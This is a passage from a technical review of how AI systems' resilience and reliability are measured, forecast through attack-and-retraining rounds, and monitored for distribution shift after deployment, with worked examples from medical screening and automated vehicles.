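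These simulations provide little evidence about how well the networks themselves recover. The researchers set the time when the transmitters came back, and the duration of the degraded state is defined as the time until then. Performance always returned to normal afterwards, so the researchers could not test a partial recovery like the one after the new scanner.

*RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a software toolkit that calculates many of these metrics from a performance curve. The paper demonstrates it on four systems that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors slowly degrade. One classifier was never updated, and its accuracy stayed below the chosen threshold of 80% throughout. The other three adapted to new data and stayed above 80% until near the end.

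The toolkit can find falls in several ways. One method treats everything between two peaks as a fall, while another fits straight lines to the curve to identify steady periods. In the curve of a system designed for lifelong learning, the first method found several falls and the second found only one. Koenig and colleagues also calculated "antifragility", meaning improvement in resilience from one disruption to the next. To their surprise, the classifier that never received an update scored highest with both methods. Antifragility measures change regardless of the starting level, so a system with poor resilience can score well by improving slightly. Koenig and colleagues concluded that such a simple definition may be inadequate.

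### Total failure, effort and retraining

Total failure can also distort the metrics. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a program that recommends actions to the operators of a small simulated power grid. They altered the measurements the program received but left the grid unchanged. Some alterations were random errors that imitated missing or faulty readings. Others were attacks, including one by a second program that had learned when and how to interfere. The grid survived for less than 30% of its normal time under the learned attack, compared with more than 90% in most cases under the random errors.

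The resilience metrics do not show such a clear difference. The learned attack caused 0.38 falls in performance per 1,000 steps, fewer than any of the random errors, which caused between 0.64 and 0.88. The area lost per 1,000 steps was 109 for the learned attack and between 47 and 146 for the random errors. This is probably because a simulation ends when the grid fails, so the performance curve leaves out the time afterwards. Teams can avoid this by counting performance as zero for the rest of the planned period.

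The results for random errors also show how uncertain such figures can be. When the chance of a new error at each step was 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the area lost was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78, respectively. Each figure is an average over 35 simulations and has no confidence interval, so the differences may be mostly noise. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what values would justify certifying a system as safe.

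A curve of task success can also leave out the effort spent on recovery. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods of controlling a household robot on 400 simulated tasks. Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded on 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's. This measure combines the extra planning, movement and risk involved in getting back on course. No method was best on every measure, and improving performance on one measure could worsen it on another. For example, a change designed to help the robot cope with greater stress raised task completion from 83% to 92% but nearly tripled the recovery cost. Nobody has yet checked whether these results carry over to physical robots.

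The army might have a similar concern. A vehicle that backs up five times before it finds a clear view may complete its mission, but the delay exposes it to attack. Conversely, a vehicle that slows to walking pace when its lens is dirty may be quite safe even though its detector is performing badly. To account for both cases, a team would have to plot the risk from the whole vehicle, roughly as *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) does for networks of connected machines.

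Developers can also train a model to recover quickly. In an earlier experiment, Moskalenko and Kharchenko (2024), in *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system*, attached small trainable modules to an image classifier for skin conditions and trained them on simulated disruptions. Corrupting a tenth of the network's parameters reduced accuracy from 0.750 to 0.722 with the modules and from 0.751 to 0.652 without them. The researchers also switched the classifier to different tasks and scored its resilience as its average performance while it learned from 20 small batches of labelled images. The modules raised this score from 0.68 to 0.80 for blood cells and from 0.74 to 0.82 for tissue samples.

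The modules had already trained on images from the same two collections as the new tasks, so these tasks were only partly new. The score also counts batches of images rather than days. Moskalenko and Kharchenko point out that labelled data usually arrive late after conditions change. In the screening programme, confirming a missed case may take months, so even if a model needs only 20 batches, collecting them could take most of a year.

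### What a resilience score can certify

The classifier's good result on blood cells does not show how it would cope with a new scanner. Barker and Ramirez Marquez (2018), in *Infrastructure Network Resilience*, note that measured resilience, like measured risk, depends on the scenario. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, find that many researchers define resilience as a general ability to cope with disruption but then measure it with a single curve of the response to one event. If dikes hold back a flood, for instance, the curve does not show how well the pumps behind them would work.

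The ability to cope can also fall while the performance curve stays flat. Halekotte and colleagues give the example of a storm that destroys a spare power line. Customers notice nothing, but the next storm could cut them off. Similarly, the vehicle's emergency brake might fail during a week in which the detector misses nobody. The curve would stay flat, but the next miss could kill someone. Engineers therefore need to inspect backups directly as well as measure performance. Halekotte and colleagues recommend using several curves and system properties as indicators of the ability to cope, but they admit that experts choose the properties with particular scenarios in mind.

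With enough curves, a team can make a statistical claim about a class of disruptions. For example, the team might require that sensitivity never drops below 0.5 and returns to 90% of its baseline within 30 days. If 59 disruptions chosen at random from the class all meet both conditions, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the class would. This is the zero-failure rule applied to disruptions instead of encounters. Someone has to decide which disruptions to sample from, because the claim covers only those. If the sample contains only different amounts of mud on a lens, the result doesn't support a claim about other kinds of disruption.

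### From scores to risk

A resilience score describes what happens if a disruption occurs. To calculate risk, the hospital also needs to know how often each disruption occurs:

$$\text{expected loss per year} = \sum_d \lambda_d\,\bar L_d,$$

where λ_d is how many times a year disruption d occurs and L̄_d is the average loss each time. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) estimates the average loss for a given weather event by simulating many ways in which the network could fail. For the screening programme, with invented frequencies, the calculation might look like this. The attack makes the classifier miss every case for 100 days before anyone notices.

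| Disruption | Times a year | Extra missed cases each time | Extra missed cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 0.5 | 53 | 26.5 |
| Image archive fault | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Attack | 0.01 | 950 | 9.5 |
| Total | | | 48 |

The programme sees 3,650 patients with the disease each year and would miss about 183 of them without disruptions. Disruptions add 48 misses, raising the miss rate from 5% to 6.3%, which is within the 8% limit. If attacks happen once in 10 years instead of once in 100, the miss rate becomes 8.7% and the programme fails, even though the classifier and its resilience scores are the same.

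An average can also make a rare disaster look mild. An attack adds 950 missed cases when it happens, but only 9.5 a year on average. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* describes a risk curve, which shows how likely each level of loss is. *Network resilience* (2020) describes another option, the probability that the loss and the recovery time both stay within set limits. Either measure would show that 950 missed cases are possible, but both still depend on the assumed frequencies.

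Those frequencies are usually the weakest part of the calculation. The hospital can look up how often it replaces scanners, but it may never have suffered an attack. To stay within the limit, attacks must occur less than about once every 13 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 40 years without an attack, and even that assumes attackers behave as they did in the past. Several similar hospitals could pool their records, although one attack might hit them all at once. A disruption that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in the table, which has the same effect as assuming it never happens.

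The hospital has much more control over how long an attack lasts. If staff could detect and stop each attack within 10 days, it would add 95 missed cases instead of 950. The programme could then stay within its limit even with three attacks every four years. About four years without an attack would be enough to rule out a rate that high.

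## Predicting failures and recovery through attack and retraining

A hospital that detects an attack on its screening classifier can switch the classifier off at once, but restoring it takes longer. The developers might retrain it on altered scans, attack it again and repeat this for several rounds. Meanwhile, the hospital will want to know how many errors the next round will reveal and when accuracy will recover. Software engineers have long asked similar questions about ordinary code, and they answer them with *reliability growth models*, which describe statistically how failures become rarer as testers find faults and programmers correct them.

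### Growth curves for ordinary software

One of the simplest is the Goel–Okumoto model, which gives the expected number of failures found by time t:

$$m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt})$$

Here a is the number of failures that endless testing would find, and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining failure. Suppose a = 100 and b = 0.1 per round. After ten rounds, the team expects to have found 63 failures, with 37 remaining. Testing then finds failures at a rate of 0.1 × 37 = 3.7 per round. That rate would fall to 0.1 per round after about 46 rounds in total.

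The model treats failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a series of random events whose average rate changes over time. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on US defence systems, lists such models alongside Bayesian and regression models. The Poisson assumption lets the team calculate probabilities as well as averages. In the example, the model predicts an average of 3.5 failures in the eleventh round, so the probability of no failures in that round is e^(−3.5), or about 3%.

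The basic model assumes that each failure reveals one fault, that programmers remove the fault permanently, and that testing is equally likely to find any remaining fault. Ordinary software violates all three assumptions to some extent. The IBM faults that Zhao described, for example, differed enormously in how often they caused failures.

The values of a and b are also hard to estimate early on. The team expects 39 failures in five rounds whether a = 100 and b = 0.1 or a = 200 and b = 0.044. Over those rounds, the two curves never differ by more than two failures, which chance variation would easily hide. After five rounds, the team can't tell whether about 61 failures remain or about 161.

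### Adding covariates

A round may reveal few failures because the software has improved or because the testers did very little. A growth model can separate these explanations if it includes *covariates*, measured quantities such as testing effort or attack strength. Lance Fiondella's group at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, which also produced the study by Faddi and colleagues, uses a discrete form of the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying patient survival. Salboukh, Silva and colleagues, in *Application of Recurrent Neural Networks to Covariate Software Defect Prediction*, give the expected number of failures found in n rounds as

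$$m(X)=\omega\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-(1-h(i))^{g(x_i)}\Big)\prod_{k=1}^{i-1}(1-h(k))^{g(x_k)},$$

$$g(x_i)=\exp(\beta_1x_{i1}+\beta_2x_{i2}+\dots+\beta_mx_{im}).$$

The total ω corresponds to a in the simpler model. The baseline hazard h(i) is the chance that round i finds a given fault that earlier rounds missed, before any adjustment for covariates. The function g adjusts that chance for the covariates x, and the coefficients β set how much each covariate matters. The product on the right is the chance that every earlier round missed the fault.

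Suppose h is always 0.1. A round with g = 1 finds 10% of the remaining faults. A round with twice the effort, g = 2, finds 1 − 0.9² = 19%, slightly less than double because the two halves of the effort sometimes find the same fault. If ω = 100, ten rounds find 65 faults with g = 1 and 88 with g = 2. When h and g stay constant, the curve has the same shape as the Goel–Okumoto curve.

The hazard can also change from round to round, for instance if testers get better at finding faults. Analysts usually try several hazard functions and sets of covariates. For each combination, they find the values of ω, β and the hazard function's parameters that make the observed counts most probable.

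### Forecasting recovery by regression

A cumulative count of failures can only rise, so a growth model can't describe accuracy that falls under attack and then recovers. The group's resilience models predict accuracy one round at a time instead. *Predicting Resilience with Neural Networks*, from 2023, uses this approach for systems in general, and Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, give the version for a classifier:

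$$r(t)=r(t-1)+\Delta r(t), \qquad \Delta r(t)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j\,x_j(t)$$

Here r(t) is performance in round t, and Δr(t) is the change since the previous round. Some covariates, such as attack strength, lower performance, while others, such as retraining, raise it. A regression with *interactions* also includes terms with products of covariates, such as β₁₂x₁(t)x₂(t), so the effect of one covariate can depend on the level of another.

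Take an invented example in which A is attack strength from 0 to 1, and E is 1 if the developers retrain the model in that round and 0 if they don't:

$$\Delta r=-0.30A+0.05E+0.20AE$$

An attack of strength 0.5 without retraining cuts accuracy from 0.70 to 0.55. If the attack continues and the developers retrain, the change in accuracy is −0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0, so accuracy stays at 0.55. If the attack then weakens to 0.2 and retraining continues, accuracy rises to 0.58. Because of the interaction, retraining adds 0.15 to the change in accuracy under the stronger attack and 0.09 under the weaker one.

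This equation doesn't cap accuracy, so it would predict 103% if those last conditions continued for another fifteen rounds. Analysts can include current accuracy as a covariate, so that gains shrink as performance improves, but an equation that fits thirty rounds well may still predict later rounds badly.

### An image classifier under repeated attack

Faddi and colleagues tried both kinds of model on an image classifier. Zheng and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with that study, describe the experiment. The researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%, which represented the level required for deployment. They kept the other 10,000 images for the attacks.

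Both attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the directions each time. If a step moves a pixel beyond the permitted change, the method brings it back to the limit. The researchers drew the size of the permitted change, ε, at random between 0 and 1, and used different ranges in different scenarios.

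In each of about 30 rounds, the researchers mixed altered and clean images, counted the classifier's mistakes, retrained it on the mixture and attacked it again. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023), the master's thesis behind the study, describes this as a game in which the attacks are meant to maximise the number of failures and the retraining is meant to minimise it.

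The researchers recorded the number of failures in each round, the attack strength, and how many of the 5,000 attacks used each method. They also recorded the learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the model), memory use, and several measures of accuracy and loss. Loss is a score that penalises wrong or unconfident answers. A second dataset used each misclassified image's position in the test sequence as its "failure time". This is an odd measure of time, because shuffling the images would change it without changing the classifier.

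To predict failures, the researchers combined covariates with six baseline hazards. They used stepwise selection, which adds one covariate at a time, and fitted each model to the first 90% of the data, leaving the last three of 30 rounds to predict. The two best models used the type III discrete Weibull and truncated logistic hazards. To predict accuracy, they compared three regression models.

According to Faddi and colleagues, growth models with covariates described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them. The regression with interactions best tracked and predicted accuracy, which fell under attack, then recovered and improved as retraining continued.

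Both findings only rank the models, and the best of several models can still be poor. Zheng and colleagues plot the best fits but report no error values. The first finding is also partly guaranteed, because a model with covariates reduces to the model without them when every β is zero. Adding covariates can therefore never lower the maximum likelihood on the same data. Only predictions for rounds not used in fitting, or a measure that penalises extra covariates, can show whether the covariates help.

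### Whether retraining removes faults

Retraining can change every parameter in a classifier, so it can cause errors on inputs the classifier used to get right. Suppose a detector makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 test images, and retraining corrects 40 of them but introduces 25 new ones. The total falls to 85, and a growth model would show an improvement. But the detector now misses 25 people it used to find, and if those people are in common positions, the vehicle may be more dangerous than before.

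*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) cites research in which training on attacked images worsened accuracy on unaltered inputs or widened the gap between training and test accuracy. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, such training nearly doubled the test error on CIFAR-10. Some reliability growth models allow for repairs that introduce new faults, but someone still has to count those faults. Teams should therefore keep the old test images and report how many errors each retraining corrects and how many it introduces.

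The total ω is harder to interpret for a classifier than for ordinary software, where doubling the number of tests finds the same faults sooner. In the image experiment, each misclassified image counts as a failure. If a classifier settles at a 20% error rate on 10,000 images, it adds 2,000 failures in every round, and the total never levels off. With 20,000 images, it would add 4,000 per round. An estimate of ω from such data depends on the size of the test and when it stops, so it is not a reliable measure of the number of faults left in the model.

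Some of those failures may also be impossible to remove. If ε uses the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey, and no retraining could then teach a classifier to tell CIFAR-10's ten categories apart.

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) also doubts that reliability must approach 100% as testing of an AI system continues. It describes a remedy that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds together two Poisson processes, one with a falling failure rate and one with a constant rate. Using the Goel–Okumoto curve for the falling part gives

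$$m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt})+ct.$$

With a = 100, b = 0.1 and c = 2, the rate after ten rounds is 5.7 instead of 3.7, and it never drops below 2. This is more realistic for a classifier that will always make some mistakes, but it assumes that c stays constant, and an opponent has an incentive to change it.

Both attack methods in the experiment follow the model's gradient, so the attacks adapted to the model, but the same two methods were used throughout. A classifier that gets better at resisting two kinds of pixel change may be no better at handling a patterned jacket. Opponents may not need access to the army's model to prepare an attack. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* notes that models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered examples. A failure curve that has been flat for ten rounds could therefore jump when an opponent tries a new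 kind of attack.

Even against a fixed set of attacks, the curve doesn't give a failure probability for ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues compare attacks to accelerated testing, in which engineers run a product under unusual stress to make it fail sooner. For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to the speed of a chemical reaction. If it shows that a component ages ten times faster in an oven, 100 hours there represent 1,000 hours of normal use. No comparable law connects failures at ε = 0.3 with missed people on a muddy track. To show that a detector misses fewer than 5 people in 1,000, the team would still need a random sample of real encounters.

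### A good fit and a forecast

Predicting three rounds is a weak test when so many models are possible. Zheng and colleagues describe the candidate covariates for the resilience regression as the other quantities recorded in each round. There are about twelve of these, and they form 66 pairs, which makes 78 possible terms for some 27 rounds of data. Stepwise selection keeps only a few terms, but with so many candidates, those few can easily match the data by chance.

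Some of the candidate predictors also come from the test whose result they are meant to predict, including the failure count and the loss on the same altered images that the researchers used to measure accuracy. If the test set has a fixed size, the failure count gives the accuracy exactly. A model that used either quantity could explain accuracy after the test but could not forecast it, because the hospital would learn that quantity and the accuracy at the same time. To forecast accuracy, the model should use only what the developers know before the round begins, such as their chosen learning rate.

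Attack strength raises a similar problem. In the experiment, the researchers knew the value of ε for the rounds they wanted to predict, but the hospital won't know the strength of next month's attack. It can use the model to estimate how far accuracy would fall at a strength of 0.3 or 0.6, but someone still has to judge how likely each strength is.

Salboukh and colleagues inadvertently show how unreliable a ranking on held-out data can be. They generated 249 rounds of artificial data from a growth model with covariates and a geometric baseline hazard, fitted several models to the first 80%, and tested them on the rest. The model with the geometric hazard had the same form as the one that generated the data, but its mean squared prediction error was 905, compared with 678 for a model with a different hazard. Since such a ranking can put the wrong model first even with 249 rounds of data,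 three held-out rounds are a weak basis for choosing a model.

In the same comparison, an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, reduced the error to 368. The 3.86-fold improvement reported in the paper is relative to the weakest of the three growth models, and the improvement over the best one is about 1.8-fold. The network made each prediction from the previous ten rounds. If those included actual counts from the test period, it had an easier task than a growth model that had to predict the whole period from earlier data.

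### Comparing training methods and planning tests

Faddi and colleagues present the models as a way to track performance and to compare training and testing methods objectively, which is a more modest aim than certifying a classifier. Most of the objections above are weaker against this use. For example, if two methods face the same attacks, the comparison doesn't depend on how often those attacks occur in real life.

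When two methods are tested under the same conditions, the team can often just compare their error rates. Covariates become useful when the conditions differ. For example, if method A makes 900 errors against attacks with an average strength of 0.3 and method B makes 1,200 against attacks averaging 0.6, a covariate model can estimate which would do better at the same strength. Because ε is chosen at random, the estimated effect of attack strength is more likely to be real. Loss and accuracy are results of training, so their coefficients don't show the effect of changes the developers might make. Training also involves chance, so the team should repeat each method several times before concluding that one is better.

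The models can also help to plan tests. C-SFRAT, a free program available from the group's web page, *Software Reliability*, recommends how to divide a testing budget among activities to find the most defects. It can also calculate the least effort needed to find a given number of defects. For a classifier, the team must first restrict the attacks to realistic ones. Otherwise the program may recommend spending the whole budget on the largest permitted changes, which cause many errors but produce images that nobody could recognise.

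### Later work and evidence from the road

Zheng and colleagues have put the experiment's data in a public repository, so other researchers can check the fits. There seem to be no independent repetitions with other classifiers and attacks, and most of the follow-up work comes from Fiondella's group. In a master's thesis, Alves da Mata (2024) reports that an LSTM's predictive error was 34 times smaller than that of a classical regression model of resilience. In *Resilience Prediction*, Salboukh, Saki and Fiondella (2026) use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. These studies may produce better forecasting tools, but they don't settle whether retraining a classifier is like removing faults.

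Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, take a more cautious view of retraining. They call it a repair but warn that an update can damage abilities the system already had. They recommend numbering each update as a new version, testing it independently, and comparing the failure rate before and after. This approach doesn't require a fixed pool of faults.

Pan and colleagues also fit a growth model to records from self-driving cars on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They count 479 disengagements (occasions when a car left autonomous mode) and estimate how the number per mile changed each month. The 95% ranges below follow from their standard errors.

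| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times the rate. The data show evidence of improvement at Cruise and Pony AI but not clearly at Waymo, whose monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would produce. Pan and colleagues widened the range to account for this. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of individual vehicles that suggested improvement at Waymo, so the conclusion about Waymo depends partly on the model.

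Even a clear fall in the disengagement rate would not prove that the software had improved. A company might have moved its cars to easier routes, and the rate leaves out dangerous situations in which nobody took control. An army would need to log the route, distance, software version and any failures for every journey to find out whether retraining had helped its vehicles.

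## Keeping the claim valid after deployment

A log of routes, distances and software versions can show whether retraining helped and when an earlier test result has stopped applying. Suppose the person detector was tested on encounters split equally between day and dusk, and passed with an upper bound of 5 misses in 1,000. If the unit then moves to a foggy region, that bound no longer applies. The detector may still work well there, but the old test doesn't support any bound for fog, not even a higher one.

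Users can also invalidate a claim by changing how they use the system. Drivers who come to trust the vehicle may send it out at 25 km/h instead of 15, so a detection that would have been in time at the lower speed comes too late. Doctors may start sending patients under 50 to a screening programme that tested its classifier on people aged 50 to 70. Retraining also invalidates the claim, because it replaces the tested model with an untested one.

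A model's performance doesn't always fall over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Owners therefore have to monitor their own systems.

### Assumptions, monitors and responses

Before deployment, the owner lists the claim's assumptions and gives each one a monitor, a threshold and a response. The list for the vehicle might begin like this (the thresholds are invented).

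| Assumption | Monitor | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most half of encounters at dusk | Monthly count from the journey log | Above 50% | Alert: recalculate the bound for the new mix |
| No fog | Visibility sensor | Below 200 m | Fall back: a driver takes over |
| Same camera, model and image processing | Start-up check of versions and of the output for a stored image | Any difference | Withdraw until retested |
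| Fewer than 5 misses in 1,000 encounters | Review of video from a second camera | 10 misses in 1,000 reviewed encounters | Withdraw until retested |

The owner should decide in advance how to respond when monitoring finds a problem, because a unit with a mission the next day will find reasons to keep using the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for warning and stopping, and retraining should be considered only after someone has found the cause of the problem.

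The last threshold in the table is 10 rather than 6 to limit false alarms. A detector exactly at the limit would produce six or more misses in 1,000 encounters 38% of the time, but ten or more only 3% of the time. However, with the higher threshold, a detector slightly over the limit may go unnoticed for a long time.

Thresholds borrowed from elsewhere may have little to do with the claim. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, which offers guidance for small medical companies, suggests an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. This index compares the expected share eᵢ of each category with the actual share aᵢ:

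$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If the expected mix is half day and half dusk, the index reaches 0.25 only when dusk makes up about 74% of encounters. At that point, a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 by day and 9 in 1,000 at dusk would miss nearly 7 in 1,000 overall, well above the limit of 5.

### Shifts in the inputs

Monitors that use only inputs need no diagnosis and no second camera. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested several on chest X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. One summarises each image as 64 numbers taken from inside the classifier and measures how much 200 recent images differ, on average, from 200 reference images. It then shuffles the 400 images between the two groups 999 times and raises an alarm if the shuffled groups rarely differ as much as the real ones.

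Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural test of drift detection in a study of 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, stayed fairly stable.

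The inputs can therefore shift without a rise in harm. When summer grass turns yellow, every image from the vehicle changes, but the detector may find people as well as before. In the earlier example with three cells, most of the images would look the same if the share of half-hidden people rose from 5% to 10%, but the miss rate would rise from 13 to 23 per 1,000.

Badea and colleagues altered the classifier's internal description of each image only in directions that its final layer ignores, so its outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The monitor of the internal description raised an alarm in all six trials, and the monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers changed the images themselves, through blur, noise, contrast and so on, the internal monitor raised alarms in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The changes were synthetic, and both main classifiers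 fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance. Two other classifiers that passed a separate quality check gave the same result for the alterations that left the outputs unchanged.

Input monitors can miss a shift until they have collected enough samples. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of male patients in an experiment, samples of 500 images never produced a significant result, but with 4,000 images the monitor detected a 40% increase. A programme that screens 1,000 patients a week would need four weeks to collect that many. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also finds that larger samples improve detection, but the improvement varies greatly with the model and method.

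Even with larger samples, input monitoring can't measure how much accuracy a model has lost, which is its main limitation. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, shows that this loss depends on how many inputs move into regions where the model errs, which no statistic can measure without true labels. Kore and colleagues still recommend input monitoring for deciding when to collect new labels. Collecting them seems the right response to an input alarm, because withdrawing the classifier at every shift would leave the hospital without it much of the time.

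Staff also need to find out why the data have changed. Scans may look different because the programme has begun to see younger patients, or because a file converter is faulty. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce the observed change on past cases with known outcomes, treating population changes separately from data faults. This lets them estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

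### The model's own uncertainty

Another kind of monitor checks whether the model's answers have become less certain. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives a network a final layer that produces a range of plausible answers to each input. For each batch of inputs, the monitor draws many alternative sets of answers and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main answers. Developers first measure this rate on ordinary data. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm when the rate is higher than, say, 90% of the values measured on ordinary data.

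On tissue images from other hospitals, the monitor detected the loss of performance in 89% of trials with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On heart-disease records from other hospitals, it detected the loss in 38%, 25% and 69% of trials with batches of 10, 20 and 50 records. These rates varied widely between repetitions, which probably explains the lower rate with batches of 20. The monitor raised few false alarms on records from a hospital where a model's performance had barely changed over several years.

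A model can also be wrong with high confidence. If the detector confidently labels a kneeling person as a bush, its uncertainty won't rise when more people kneel. *When to Trust a PFN* describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the inputs shift and the model's confidence also drops. This rule raised the average share of harmless shifts that caused no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But with an overconfident model, the rule would suppress true alarms.

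The value of such a monitor also depends on which harm matters. Badea and colleagues used the change in average output probability to predict the rise in the Brier score, the squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The prediction error was less than half the error from assuming the average rise. When they predicted the loss of F1 at a fixed threshold, which is closer to counting missed cases and unnecessary referrals, the error was 1.74 times the error from assuming the average loss. A hospital concerned with missed cases would therefore have done better to assume the average loss than to use this monitor's estimate.

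### Confirmed outcomes and the detection delay

Confirmed outcomes measure harm directly, but they arrive slowly. Suppose a smaller screening programme has a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90, and a change in the scanner lowers it to 0.80. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of diseased patients it needs is

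$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.80\times0.20}}{0.90-0.80}\right)^2\approx 69,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution for a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. (Because misses come in whole numbers, an exact rule for 69 patients, with an alarm at 12 misses, has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall.)

With ten diseased patients a week, the hospital needs seven weeks to see 69 of them. If confirming who had the disease takes another eight weeks, the alarm comes after about 15 weeks. By then, the classifier has missed about 15 more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity.

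Even this slow test is impossible if the hospital follows up only the patients the classifier refers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the classifier wrongly refers 5% of healthy patients. When sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the hospital confirms 80 cases instead of 90 and has no record of the ten extra missed cases, so it looks as if the disease has become slightly less common. The share of referred patients who have the disease drops only from 15.4% to 13.9%.

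*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI labels normal. This reveals missed cases but requires a lot of reading. In the screening example, the fall in sensitivity raises the share of missed cases among unreferred patients from about 1 to 2 per 1,000. Detecting this rise with the same error rates takes about 7,600 re-read scans, even if the radiologists make no mistakes. A programme that screens 1,000 patients a week and re-reads a tenth of the unreferred scans would need more than a year and a half to re-read that many.

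Each repeated test increases the chance of a false alarm, just as it increases the chance of a lucky pass. Testing seven groups of 69 patients a year gives the hospital a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the average error since deployment that holds at all checks simultaneously. Their monitor raises an alarm only when this bound exceeds the sum of a tolerance and an upper bound on the original error.

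The method also needs fewer confirmed outcomes. Another model supplies provisional labels for the unconfirmed cases, and the confirmed cases are used to correct its bias. If the provisional labels give a 12% error rate, but on confirmed cases they understate the true rate by 3 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 15%.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images and provided one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. Their monitor raised an alarm about 160 steps after the error crossed the limit, compared with about 200 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, which is rather high for hospital use.

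An average since deployment also reacts slowly when the system has a long good record. If the classifier misses 10% of cases for 100 weeks and then 20%, the average takes another 100 weeks to reach 15%. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions the CUSUM chart, which avoids this problem. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, the chart adds 0.69 to a running score for each missed case and subtracts 0.12 for each case found. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of successes can't offset later misses. The hospital sets the score that triggers an alarm, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

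Earlier signs may help in the meantime. In the four hospital systems Kopanitsa followed, missing and late inputs indicated trouble early, while outcome records lagged. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, often drifted before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients. Kopanitsa also warns that using a model can influence the outcomes staff record.

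### A shift alarm inside a safety model

An alarm is more useful if the vehicle can assess its implications for safety. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tried this in a simulated convoy of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. They trained a classifier on a German collection of over 50,000 sign images in 43 categories. A monitor called SafeML compares the colours in each new image with those in training images from the category the classifier chose. It marks the image as unreliable if the difference in any of the three colour channels is statistically significant at the 1% level.

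A Bayesian network, which links variables by conditional probabilities, combines the mark with the reported speed limit, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. It calculates the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the machine learning. If the machine learning fails critically, the vehicle switches to a simpler mode of cruise control.

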